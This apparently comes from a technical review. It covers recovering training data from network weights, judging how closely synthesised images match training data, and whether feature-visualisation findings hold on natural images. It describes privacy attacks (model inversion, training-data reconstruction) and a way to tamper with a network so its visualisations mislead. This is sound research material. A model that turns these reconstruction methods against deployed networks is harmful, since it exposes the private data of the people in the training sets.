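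| Training images | Neurons per hidden layer | Good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from CIFAR-10, two classes | 50 | 10 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10, two classes | 1,000 | 40 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10, ten classes | 1,000 | 101 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 10,000 | a few dozen |

Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that having more classes puts more examples on the margin. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly. In the largest experiment, most examples were on or near the margin, yet the search recovered fewer than 1 in 50 of them well, so being on the margin is not enough for recovery.

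They also found a version of the equation that does not require training to approach a distant limit. Suppose training includes weight decay, which adds $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the total loss. When training converges, the gradient of this sum is zero, which gives

$$\theta = -\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial\Phi}\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. This holds for any differentiable loss, including squared error, and does not require a homogeneous network. Examples with a high loss were the easiest to recover. Weight decay removed the need for small starting weights and made it possible to recover images from a small network with one convolutional layer.

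*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) still describes this kind of reconstruction as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

### One neuron and two datasets

A network with one ReLU neuron shows why the equation may not identify the data. Let

$$\Phi(x) = v\,\max(0,\,w\cdot x), \qquad w = \big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\,0\big), \quad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},$$

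and suppose that the only training example is $(2,0)$, with label $+1$. The neuron's input is $w\cdot x = \sqrt2$, so the output is 1 and the example lies on the margin. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $vx = (\sqrt2, 0)$, and the gradient with respect to $v$ is $w\cdot x = \sqrt2$. Multiplying both by $\lambda = \tfrac12$ gives exactly $w$ and $v$, so the KKT conditions hold.

Now replace that example with two positive examples, $(2,t)$ and $(2,-t)$, each with multiplier $\tfrac14$. Both still produce an output of 1, because $w$ ignores the second coordinate. The gradients with respect to $w$ are $(\sqrt2,\, t/\sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt2,\, -t/\sqrt2)$. Their weighted sum is

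$$\tfrac14\big(\sqrt2,\,\tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\big) + \tfrac14\big(\sqrt2,\,-\tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\big) = \big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\,0\big) = w,$$

and the gradients with respect to $v$ again add up to $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$. The conditions hold for every $t$, whether it is 0.1 or a million.

These weights are the only KKT point for each dataset, so gradient flow that fits either one converges to the same direction. In that limit, no method, including a better search, could determine from the weights which dataset produced them.

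### Merging and splitting examples

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the same ambiguity arises in larger ReLU networks. Each input activates some of a network's ReLUs, and the rest output zero. For inputs with the same activation pattern, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x)$ is $Ax + c$ for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $c$. Examples of the same class that share a pattern therefore affect the equation only through their total multiplier and weighted average.

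This allows two operations. Merging replaces two examples that have the same label and activation pattern with their average, weighted by their multipliers, and adds the multipliers together. Splitting replaces an example $x$ that has multiplier $\lambda$ with two examples:

$$x+\alpha\nu \text{ with multiplier } \frac{\beta\lambda}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad x-\beta\nu \text{ with multiplier } \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha+\beta} .$$

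Here $\nu$ is any direction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive distances small enough to preserve the activation pattern and the classification. The one-neuron example is a split with $\alpha=\beta=t$.

For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues prove that the false examples can be arbitrarily far from every real one if the training data does not span the input space. Some direction is then orthogonal to all the training examples. At a KKT point, each first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of the training examples, so shifting an input along that direction does not change any neuron's output. Examples on the margin therefore stay there however far they are shifted, and even an attacker who knew the right margin could not rule them out.

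The assumption holds whenever there are fewer examples than values in each input. For instance, 500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions of their pixel space. The assumption can hold even when there are more equations than unknowns, because many of the equations are redundant.

### Prior knowledge and longer training

Knowing the valid range of pixel values rules out the most distant false solutions, so the success of Haim and colleagues does not contradict the theorem. Refael and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge matters. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin in 784 dimensions, then started the search at various distances. The reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. The loss finished between 330 and 332 in every run, so it was almost no help in telling good reconstructions from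 bad ones.

They also shifted the pixel values of CIFAR-10 training images by a constant that the attacker did not know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. Many looked like averages of several images, which is what merging would produce. A secret shift might therefore protect the data, but Refael and colleagues caution that an attacker may be able to infer the data's range from the network.

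A realistic appearance is not sufficient evidence that a reconstructed image was in the training set. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) describes searches that started from realistic images outside the training set and quickly converged to results that did not resemble the training data at all.

Refael and colleagues also conclude that training examples are harder to reconstruct from more thoroughly trained networks. Before training converges, the first-layer weights are not exactly a sum of training examples, so a neuron may respond slightly to a direction that is absent from the data. Moving an example far enough in that direction eventually switches a ReLU on or off, which limits how far a split can go. This limit increases as the weights get closer to satisfying the equation.

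Haim and colleagues reported the opposite, that longer training improved their reconstructions, although the quality was very similar after 10,000 and a million steps. The claims may be compatible, because Refael and colleagues' theorems limit how far false solutions can be from the data, while Haim and colleagues measured how close a search came to real images when it started with suitable pixel values. Longer training could make the real images fit the equation better while also allowing false solutions farther from the data.

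### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Under some assumptions, training examples are recoverable in principle. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) showed how to construct a finite set of candidate points from a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are single numbers. At least a constant fraction of the candidates are training points.

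Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, replaced the ReLU in two-layer networks with a power, $\sigma(t)=t^k$. When $k=1$, the KKT equations depend on the data only through the sum $\sum_i\lambda_iy_ix_i$. When $k=2$, they depend only on the matrix $\sum_i\lambda_iy_ix_ix_i^{\top}$, and many different datasets share the same matrix. When $k$ is 3 or more, the equations involve products of at least three coordinates, collected in the tensor

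$$\mathcal T = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i\, x_i^{\otimes k} .$$

Unlike a matrix, such a tensor can usually be broken down into its individual examples in only one way, provided the examples are linearly independent and have length 1. For inputs with $d$ values, the network must also have at least $\binom{d+k-2}{k-1}$ sufficiently varied neurons to determine the tensor.

The required width, which Shen and colleagues call moderate, is very large for images. With $k=3$ it is $d(d+1)/2$, or 307,720 neurons for MNIST and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. The data must also meet a demanding condition, that exactly $d$ examples lie on the margin. Each neuron's weight vector is a combination of margin examples, so the neurons can be varied enough only if those examples span the input space, and the examples must also be linearly independent.

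The "sample splitting" in the paper's subtitle is a search technique, separate from the uniqueness result. When the search stalls, the algorithm replaces a candidate with two nearby ones, each with half the multiplier, in a direction that lowers the reconstruction loss. In a test with 100 training images, splitting improved 21 of the 25 reconstructions selected for comparison on CIFAR-10, and the same number on MNIST.

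Another experiment applied Haim and colleagues' original search to a network trained on 500 images. The search's loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse. One would expect this if the search can reduce its loss by moving towards false solutions.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, obtained a recovery guarantee by changing the network and giving the attacker more information. Their theorem covers a two-layer network whose random first layer stays fixed during training. Gradient descent trains the second layer on squared error, and the attacker knows that layer's initial weights. Every training example contributes to the change in those weights, so recovery is not limited to examples on the margin.

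The random first layer also prevents the kind of split that works in ReLU networks, because its neurons respond to all directions, including those absent from the data. The activation function must be bounded, smooth enough and not a polynomial, which allows the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent but rules out the ReLU. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, different weighted sets of examples always produce different weight changes, and a wide enough finite network comes close to this.

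The theorem also assumes that all examples have the same known length, that they are at least $\Delta$ apart, and that none has a negligible effect on the weights. With high probability, an exact solution to the reconstruction problem then includes a point within $\Delta$ of each training example.

The width that guarantees this grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples, which is a factor of 100 million for 100 examples. It also grows with the input dimension, but if the data lies in a known subspace, only the dimension of that subspace matters.

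When every layer is trained, Tansley and colleagues estimate the subspace from the change in the first-layer weights, since those updates are built from the inputs. On synthetic data that occupied 30 of 60 dimensions, searching only within the estimated subspace roughly halved the width needed for good reconstructions. They also reconstructed sets of 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 images from ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. Estimating the subspace this way requires the network's starting weights, which an analyst who downloads a network usually lacks unless it is a fine-tuned version of a public model.

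Supplying candidate examples makes the problem much easier. Golbari and colleagues fix a pool of real images that contains at least part of the training set, and solve only for the multipliers. The solution is unique if there are fewer candidates than weights and the candidates' gradients are linearly independent. Large multipliers indicate likely training examples. Both this approach and methods that select a language model's likely training text from a collection require the analyst to already have the right data.

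### Margin examples and the training distribution

Even someone who recovered the margin examples perfectly would learn little about the training distribution. The single neuron above has the same limiting weights for any set of positive examples whose first coordinate is at least 2, as long as some examples with a first coordinate of exactly 2 lie on both sides of the horizontal axis. Within those constraints, the second coordinate can follow almost any distribution, and there can be ten examples far from the margin or ten billion, clustered or spread out.

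In realistic networks, the margin examples are the ones the network classifies least confidently, so they are likely an unrepresentative sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also concludes that leakage from neural networks is concentrated on these examples. A typical cat image that the network classifies easily may have a multiplier of zero, even if the training set contained thousands of similar images.

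Reconstructing training examples can depend on already knowing the distribution. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a sufficiently accurate test of whether an example belongs to the training set can be turned into a method for reconstructing training examples. The proof assumes that the attacker designs the data distribution and knows the parameter that generated the data. An analyst trying to learn the distribution from the weights does not have that information.

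## Measuring how closely synthesised inputs match the training data

Researchers can check a reconstructed training example against the original. But most synthesised inputs have no single original, so researchers compare them as a group with the training data, or test whether other networks respond to them as they do to real data. The usual measures depend on different properties, so a set of images can score well on one and badly on another.

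### Recognition by other networks

The simplest test is to classify the images with networks that weren't used to make them. Yin and colleagues inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and counted how often other ImageNet classifiers chose the intended class.

| Classifier | DeepDream images recognised | DeepInversion images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the inverted network) | 100% | 100% |
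| ResNet-18 | 28.0% | 94.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 27.6% | 92.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.9% | 90.9% |
| VGG-11 | 6.7% | 80.1% |

DeepInversion's images clearly contain class information that is not specific to one network. But the ResNet-18's accuracy is much higher on these images than on real ImageNet photographs, where it is only 69.8%, and a gap this large is a sign that the two sets do not match. The synthesised images probably lack the awkward angles and competing objects that make photographs hard to classify.

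The test also does not measure variety, since a thousand images, one per class, could score 100%. And it assumes that an image that fools one network will not fool another.

### The 2025 re-evaluation of model inversion

Research on privacy attacks depends heavily on that assumption. After inverting a face-recognition network, researchers use a second network, trained on the same private photographs for the same task, to check whether the result shows the right person. Recent papers report success rates above 90% by this standard.

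Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested the standard on 27 combinations of attacks, defences, networks and datasets. Most of the attacks search the inputs $w$ of a generator $G$, trained on public images, for the one that minimises

$$-\log P_T(y\mid G(w)) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{prior}}(w),$$

where $P_T$ is the target network's probability for the person $y$. The generator ensures that nearly every result looks like a face, though it may be the wrong face.

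Ho and colleagues replaced the second network with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images and text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They treated Gemini's answers as correct and calculated how often the standard evaluation network accepted images that Gemini rejected. This false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99% across the 23 combinations without a defence.

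For one attack on a ResNet-18, the measured success rate fell from 91.39% to 28.37% when Gemini replaced the evaluation network as the judge. The evaluation network had accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those it rejected, so its output was almost useless for judging likeness. When another attack used a generator trained on artistic portraits, the success rate was 72.50% under the standard evaluation and 1.56% under Gemini.

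An attack of this kind searches for any pattern that raises the target network's output, even if a person would not associate it with the target. Networks trained on the same photographs and labels tend to learn many of the same patterns, including ones that people do not notice. An image optimised against one network can therefore also produce a confident answer from another trained on the same data.

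Ho and colleagues tested this explanation with reconstructions that did not resemble the target. The evaluation network accepted 89.04% of them, but only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random identity, so it did not accept faces indiscriminately. The comparison may still overstate the role of fooling patterns. Unlike the photographs, the reconstructions were optimised towards the target, so some may have been accepted because they had the right hair or face shape, even though they were not good likenesses.

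In attacks on a ResNet-101, defences reduced the false-positive rate from 82.71% to 31.27% when the early layers kept weights learned from public data, and to 14.90% with a change to the training labels. Ho and colleagues argue that such defences make the target network less similar to the evaluation network, so fewer of the patterns that fool the target also fool the evaluation network.

Gemini also accepts some false matches. On 215 reconstructions for which at least three of four people agreed, it accepted 22.88% of those that people rejected, compared with 4.41% for real photographs of different people. Another comparison with human judgements gave false-positive rates of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the standard method. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the standard method was clearly less reliable than Gemini.

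These rates do not apply directly to DeepInversion, which uses no generator trained on real images and usually targets object classes. An attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier, which is somewhat closer to DeepInversion's setting, had a false-positive rate of 57.73%. DeepInversion's published images show recognisable objects, so fooling patterns cannot explain all of its 80.1% score on VGG-11, but nobody knows how much they contribute.

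### Inception score

The Inception score also relies on a classifier, usually an Inception network trained on ImageNet, but it takes some account of variety. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) writes it as a difference between two entropies:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y\mid x).$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities after they are averaged over all the images, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the average entropy of the class probabilities for each image. A high score requires the classifier to be confident about individual images and its predictions to be spread over many classes across the set. A generator that produces $k$ classes equally often, each recognised with certainty, scores $k$, so the maximum on ImageNet is 1,000.

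| Images | Width in pixels | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photographs | 256 | 377 |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 256 | 234 |
| Synthesised from a robust classifier | 224 | 259.0 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 178.0 |
| DeepInversion | 224 | 60.6 |
| DeepDream | 224 | 6.2 |

The scores for photographs come from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN. The paper attributes the gap between those scores to the Inception network having been trained on the first set. BigGAN's score depends on the version. Yin and colleagues also list 202.6 for a deeper version, and Santurkar and colleagues give 233.1.

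DeepInversion's Inception Score of 60.6 is surprisingly low for images that Inception-V3 classified correctly 92.7% of the time. If the images covered all 1,000 classes equally, Inception-V3's average uncertainty about an image was equal to that of an even choice among 16 or 17 classes. Inception-V3 may have ranked the right class first without much confidence, or the images that Yin and colleagues scored may have covered the classes unevenly.

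The Inception score does not compare synthesised images with real ones. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) points out that one perfect image per class is enough for a perfect score. The images need not be perfect either. *A Note on the Inception Score* reports a score of 986.10 for images made by starting from random ones and taking gradient steps to make the classifier confident. This is essentially model inversion without an image prior, so the score is particularly unsuitable for judging inversion. The robust classifier's images scored higher than validation photographs, which Santurkar and colleagues attribute to the images being essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks.

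### Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does use real images. It passes both sets through Inception-V3, takes the 2,048 features before the final layer, and summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, give the formula as

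$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2 .$$

Lower is better. On this measure the robust classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4, which reverses their order on the Inception score.

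*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) interprets FID as a distance between two Gaussian distributions fitted to the features. Two distributions with the same mean and variance therefore have an FID of zero even if their shapes differ, like the uniform distribution and the pair of normal classes compared earlier. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) plotted randomly chosen features from four ImageNet networks and found that none looked Gaussian. The features cannot be negative, and many values are close to zero.

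FID also depends on the number of images. The means of two samples of $n$ values from the same distribution differ slightly, with an expected squared difference of $2\sigma^2/n$. These differences add up over 2,048 features and make the distance positive even between identical distributions. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that this bias varies between generators, so using the same number of images for each does not make a comparison fair. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes FID as a standard tool and its bias as large enough to affect comparisons between models.

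*F?D* (2023) says an accurate estimate requires at least 50,000 images. At DeepInversion's original speed of 47 seconds per image, synthesising 50,000 would take about 650 GPU hours.

### Scoring with the statistics being optimised

FID compares the means and covariances of the features that an ImageNet classifier computes for real and synthesised images. DeepInversion optimises its images to match feature means and variances in another ImageNet classifier, so a good FID score partly results from that objective. It is therefore weaker evidence that the images resemble the training data than the same score from a method that never used such statistics.

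Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed how far FID can improve without better images. For each of five datasets, they generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, chose sampling weights that minimised FID, which uses Inception features, and drew 50,000 images using those weights. FID fell by between 42% and 72%, but the selected images showed no clear improvement. When the researchers recalculated the distance with features from a ResNet-50, which, like Inception, was trained on ImageNet, it fell by 17% to 42%. With CLIP features, it fell by only 4% to 11%.

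Matching the statistics of one ImageNet classifier can improve a score computed with another. The same effect is likely in DeepInversion, although it works in the opposite direction, matching a ResNet's statistics and computing the score with Inception.

The circularity is only partial, because FID includes the covariances between features, while DeepInversion constrains each channel separately. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in real images and 0 in synthesised ones. A penalty on means and variances would be zero, but the FID for these two features would be about 0.42.

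Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking any improvement in FID with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet, such as CLIP. They found that a generator trained with help from an ImageNet classifier matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces, but StyleGAN2, whose faces were less distorted, scored better on the CLIP-based distance. This check is even more important for DeepInversion, which depends much more heavily on an ImageNet classifier.

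### Precision, recall and nearest neighbours

FID combines realism and variety in one number. *F?D* describes two separate measures, precision for the quality of the samples and recall for their coverage. A common version draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthesised images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around the synthesised images. A set of realistic but near-identical dog images would have high precision and very low recall.

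Recall is therefore the more useful of the two for judging whether synthesised images can replace a dataset. But both measures usually rely on features from ImageNet classifiers. If those features don't capture the background, synthesised images with plain green backgrounds can appear to cover photographs taken in forests and gardens.

The evidence on DeepInversion's coverage is less formal. Yin and colleagues plotted training photographs and synthesised images of handheld computers along two directions in a ResNet-50's feature space. The synthesised images spread over a wider area after each round of Adaptive DeepInversion. This supports the claim that the adaptive term increases variety, but two directions out of 2,048 can show only a small part of what the synthesised images miss.

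Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far each synthesised image is from the closest training image. A very small distance suggests a copy, especially if new photographs from the same distribution are usually farther from their closest training images. Yin and colleagues found that their synthesised images of handheld computers differed from the nearest training photographs, and took this as a sign that the method captures the distribution instead of memorising inputs. Although this is good evidence against copying, it is weak evidence about the distribution because images of something else entirely would also differ from the training photographs.

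Every synthesised image could lie near the same few training photographs, so small distances do not show that the synthesised images cover the training set. Distance also depends on the space in which it is measured. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel space. In feature space, an adversarial image can lie close to real images without looking like them.

### Classifiers that tell real from synthesised

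A more demanding test is to train a new classifier to separate real images from synthesised ones, then measure its accuracy on images it has not seen. If the two sets are equally large, the best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p_r, p_g),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. Only identical distributions hold every classifier to 50%. In practice, an accuracy near 50% may also mean that the classifier was too weak or had too little data.

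High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it shows that a difference exists but not whether the difference matters for a particular use. A faint tint in every synthesised image, for example, would allow perfect separation even if the images were otherwise excellent.

Continual learning, in which a network must learn new classes without forgetting old ones, provides an indirect version of this test. An engineer who no longer has the old photographs can train the network on synthesised images of the old classes mixed with real images of the new ones. Yin and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, adding either 200 species of birds or 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the old and new datasets.

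| Images of the old classes | Birds added | Flowers added |
|---|---|---|
| None (LwF.MC, the baseline) | 47.64% | 67.23% |
| DeepDream | 63.00% | 79.84% |
| DeepInversion | 67.61% | 80.85% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 69.12% | 80.71% |

In this version of the task, DeepInversion's images worked nearly as well as real photographs. DeepDream's much poorer images did only somewhat worse, so good performance does not require much resemblance to the training data. When the old and new classes were similar, such as random groups from one dataset, DeepInversion did no better than the baseline and sometimes slightly worse.

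*Always Be Dreaming* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) traced this failure to the difference between real and synthesised images. During training, the network sees only synthetic images of the old classes and only real images of the new ones. It can therefore separate old classes from new ones by detecting synthetic images, without learning how the classes differ. As a result, it tends to assign real images of old classes to new classes.

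To test this, they trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on ten others, using synthesised images of the first ten. They compared groups of images by the distance between their average features, scaled by how much each feature varies:

$$\mathrm{MID} = \left\lVert\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sigma_a}\right\rVert_2 .$$

In feature space, real images of the old classes were farther from synthesised images of those classes than from real images of the new classes. Whether an image was real or synthesised therefore affected its features more than whether its class was old or new. This result suggests that a separate classifier would detect synthesised images well, though Smith and colleagues did not train one.

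They then changed the training so that detecting synthetic images no longer helped. The loss for learning new classes compared only those classes with one another, and a separate term preserved the features that mattered most for the old classes. Only the final layer learned to separate old classes from new ones. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes learned in each of ten steps, this raised final accuracy from 10.9% to 33.7%. The baseline without old images reached 9.2%, and a network trained on all the classes together reached 69.9%.

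Both methods used the same kind of synthesised images, made by a generator trained to match the saved statistics. The images therefore contained much useful information about the old classes, even though the network easily distinguished them from real ones. A method that kept 2,000 real images reached 45.9%, so the synthesised images were still a poor substitute for photographs.

### Individual examples, distributions and rare cases

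Of these measures, only nearest-neighbour distance can identify a copy of a particular training image, and it requires the training set. Recognition by other networks can only suggest that an image shows the right person or class. FID, recall and classifiers that detect synthetic images compare whole distributions, and they also need real images. Researchers can use these measures to test an inversion method on a public dataset, but an analyst who has only a network has to assume that the method works as well on that network.

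None of the measures is sensitive to rare cases. Suppose one feature follows a standard normal distribution in 99.9% of training images and a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1 in the other 0.1%. Synthesised images that match the large group perfectly and omit the small one would have an FID of about 0.0002 on this feature, the same as if every value had shifted by 0.013. Omitting the small group can lower recall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the best possible classifier for detecting synthetic images would be correct about 50.05% of the time. The Inception score might not change.

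Calculating recall on the small group alone would reveal the omission, but this requires knowing that the group exists and having examples of it, which is unlikely for a hidden backdoor trigger.

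## Whether mechanisms found on synthesised images hold on natural images

A set of synthesised images can match photographs on average and still activate a network in unusual ways, so a mechanism found on such images may not hold for photographs. Most of the evidence comes from feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate one unit (a neuron or a channel) as strongly as possible. These usually activate the rest of the network quite differently from photographs, and people learn less from them than from well-chosen photographs. Images that match the saved batch-normalisation statistics may do better, but the most direct test of them covers only whole layers.

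### What carrying over requires

A mechanism found on synthesised images holds on natural images if natural images activate the same units, removing those units has the same effect on the output, and the analyst's explanation predicts the network's behaviour on natural images the analyst has not seen. A mechanism can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ from two earlier units. On photographs of dogs, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the output is 1, and setting either input to zero turns the unit off. On an image optimised for the unit, both inputs might be 3. The output is then 5, and setting either input to zero still leaves 2. The same units are active in both cases. But an analyst with only the optimised image would conclude that either input is enough to activate the unit, when on photographs it needs both.

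The explanation can be wrong even when the activations and the effects of removal agree. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation of that unit could show a realistic cow on grass and activate the network much as the photographs do. The analyst would probably conclude that the unit detects cows, and would discover the mistake only by testing a photograph of a cow that isn't on grass.

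### The activation-similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations and photographs activate the same units. They used Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and visualised units in its last layer. Each of these units corresponds to one class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. They passed both sets of images through the network and compared the activations at every layer.

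Their measure was Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each image and calculates how well two rankings agree. At each layer they found the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, $s_{\mathrm{vis}}$. They also found it for pairs of photographs from the same class, $s_{\mathrm{same}}$, and from different classes, $s_{\mathrm{diff}}$. They then rescaled the first of these:

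$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\mathrm{vis}} - s_{\mathrm{diff}}}{s_{\mathrm{same}} - s_{\mathrm{diff}}} .$$

A score of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of something else do. For example, if the three correlations were 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be 0.1.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The score rose in the last third.

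The low scores continued past the earliest layers into middle layers whose units respond to textures and parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not matter much, since a useful visualisation could differ from a photograph in its colours and edges. The rise near the end provides limited reassurance, because the optimisation directly increases the activation of a last-layer unit, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can result from different paths through the earlier ones.

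To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way, they recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class within either collection still had much more similar activations than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph did. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result, although visualisations may simply be much further from ImageNet than either collection is.

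The experiment was fairly small because a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. It used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each and a sample of the possible pairs. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Some of the difference may come from image layout. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112×112 positions), and the check compares them position by position. Visualisations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, while a photograph usually has one main object. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much of the difference remains when position is ignored.

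Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations display arbitrary pictures while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Even a perfect visualisation only gives the input at which a unit's activation is highest, so a better optimiser would not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing this input barely constrains the unit's activations on other inputs. Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact inputs $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ that minimise and maximise a function $f$, along with the values $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and must predict $f(x)$ for every other input.

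Always guessing the midpoint of the range gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. By the theorem, no other rule guarantees a smaller maximum error, even if the analyst knows that $f$ is a neural network that minimises a standard training loss.

The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes. For inputs between 0 and 1, take

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\,2x).$$

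Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. At $x=\tfrac12$ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$ for one of them. Small ReLU networks can compute both. Each function reaches one of its extremes along a flat stretch, but tilting that stretch slightly would make the extreme unique and hardly change the argument.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier task of deciding whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows when each task is possible for every function of a given kind. "Linear" here allows a constant term.

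| What the analyst knows about the function | Can predict its value? | Can tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear | No | No |
| It always increases, or always decreases | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
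| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Two pixels are enough to show the surprising result for linear functions. The functions $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$, but they differ at $(1,1)$, where the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity depends on limiting each pixel to a fixed range. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on large inputs could remove it, because the best input for a linear function would then point in the direction of its weights.

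All these results concern the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units whose extremes are misleading, but they tested a related prediction, that people find simpler units easier to interpret. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (correlation −0.36). A second measure of simplicity was essentially uncorrelated with performance (0.02), so the evidence is preliminary.

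The theorem's objection to synthesised images also applies to explaining a unit by the photographs that activate it most, because two functions can have the same ten highest-scoring photographs and differ nearly everywhere else. An analyst who has the network can compute a unit's activation on as many other inputs as they like, but without data it is hard to know which of those inputs resemble the ones the network will be given.

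### How well people predict activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that people can nonetheless learn something from images that maximise a channel's activation. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception-V1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either feature visualisations or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly.

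In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones, and close to the chance level of 50% with none. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confidently, with natural references. The gap in accuracy was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones.

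The pattern held for most layers. People experienced with convolutional networks did no better than people who weren't, and choosing channels with a reputation for clear visualisations made no significant difference.

This experiment tests whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour on unseen real inputs. With synthetic images, participants did better than chance, which does not contradict the theorem because people's assumptions can suit the particular units they are shown. But in the second experiment, participants made about three times as many mistakes with synthetic references as with natural ones.

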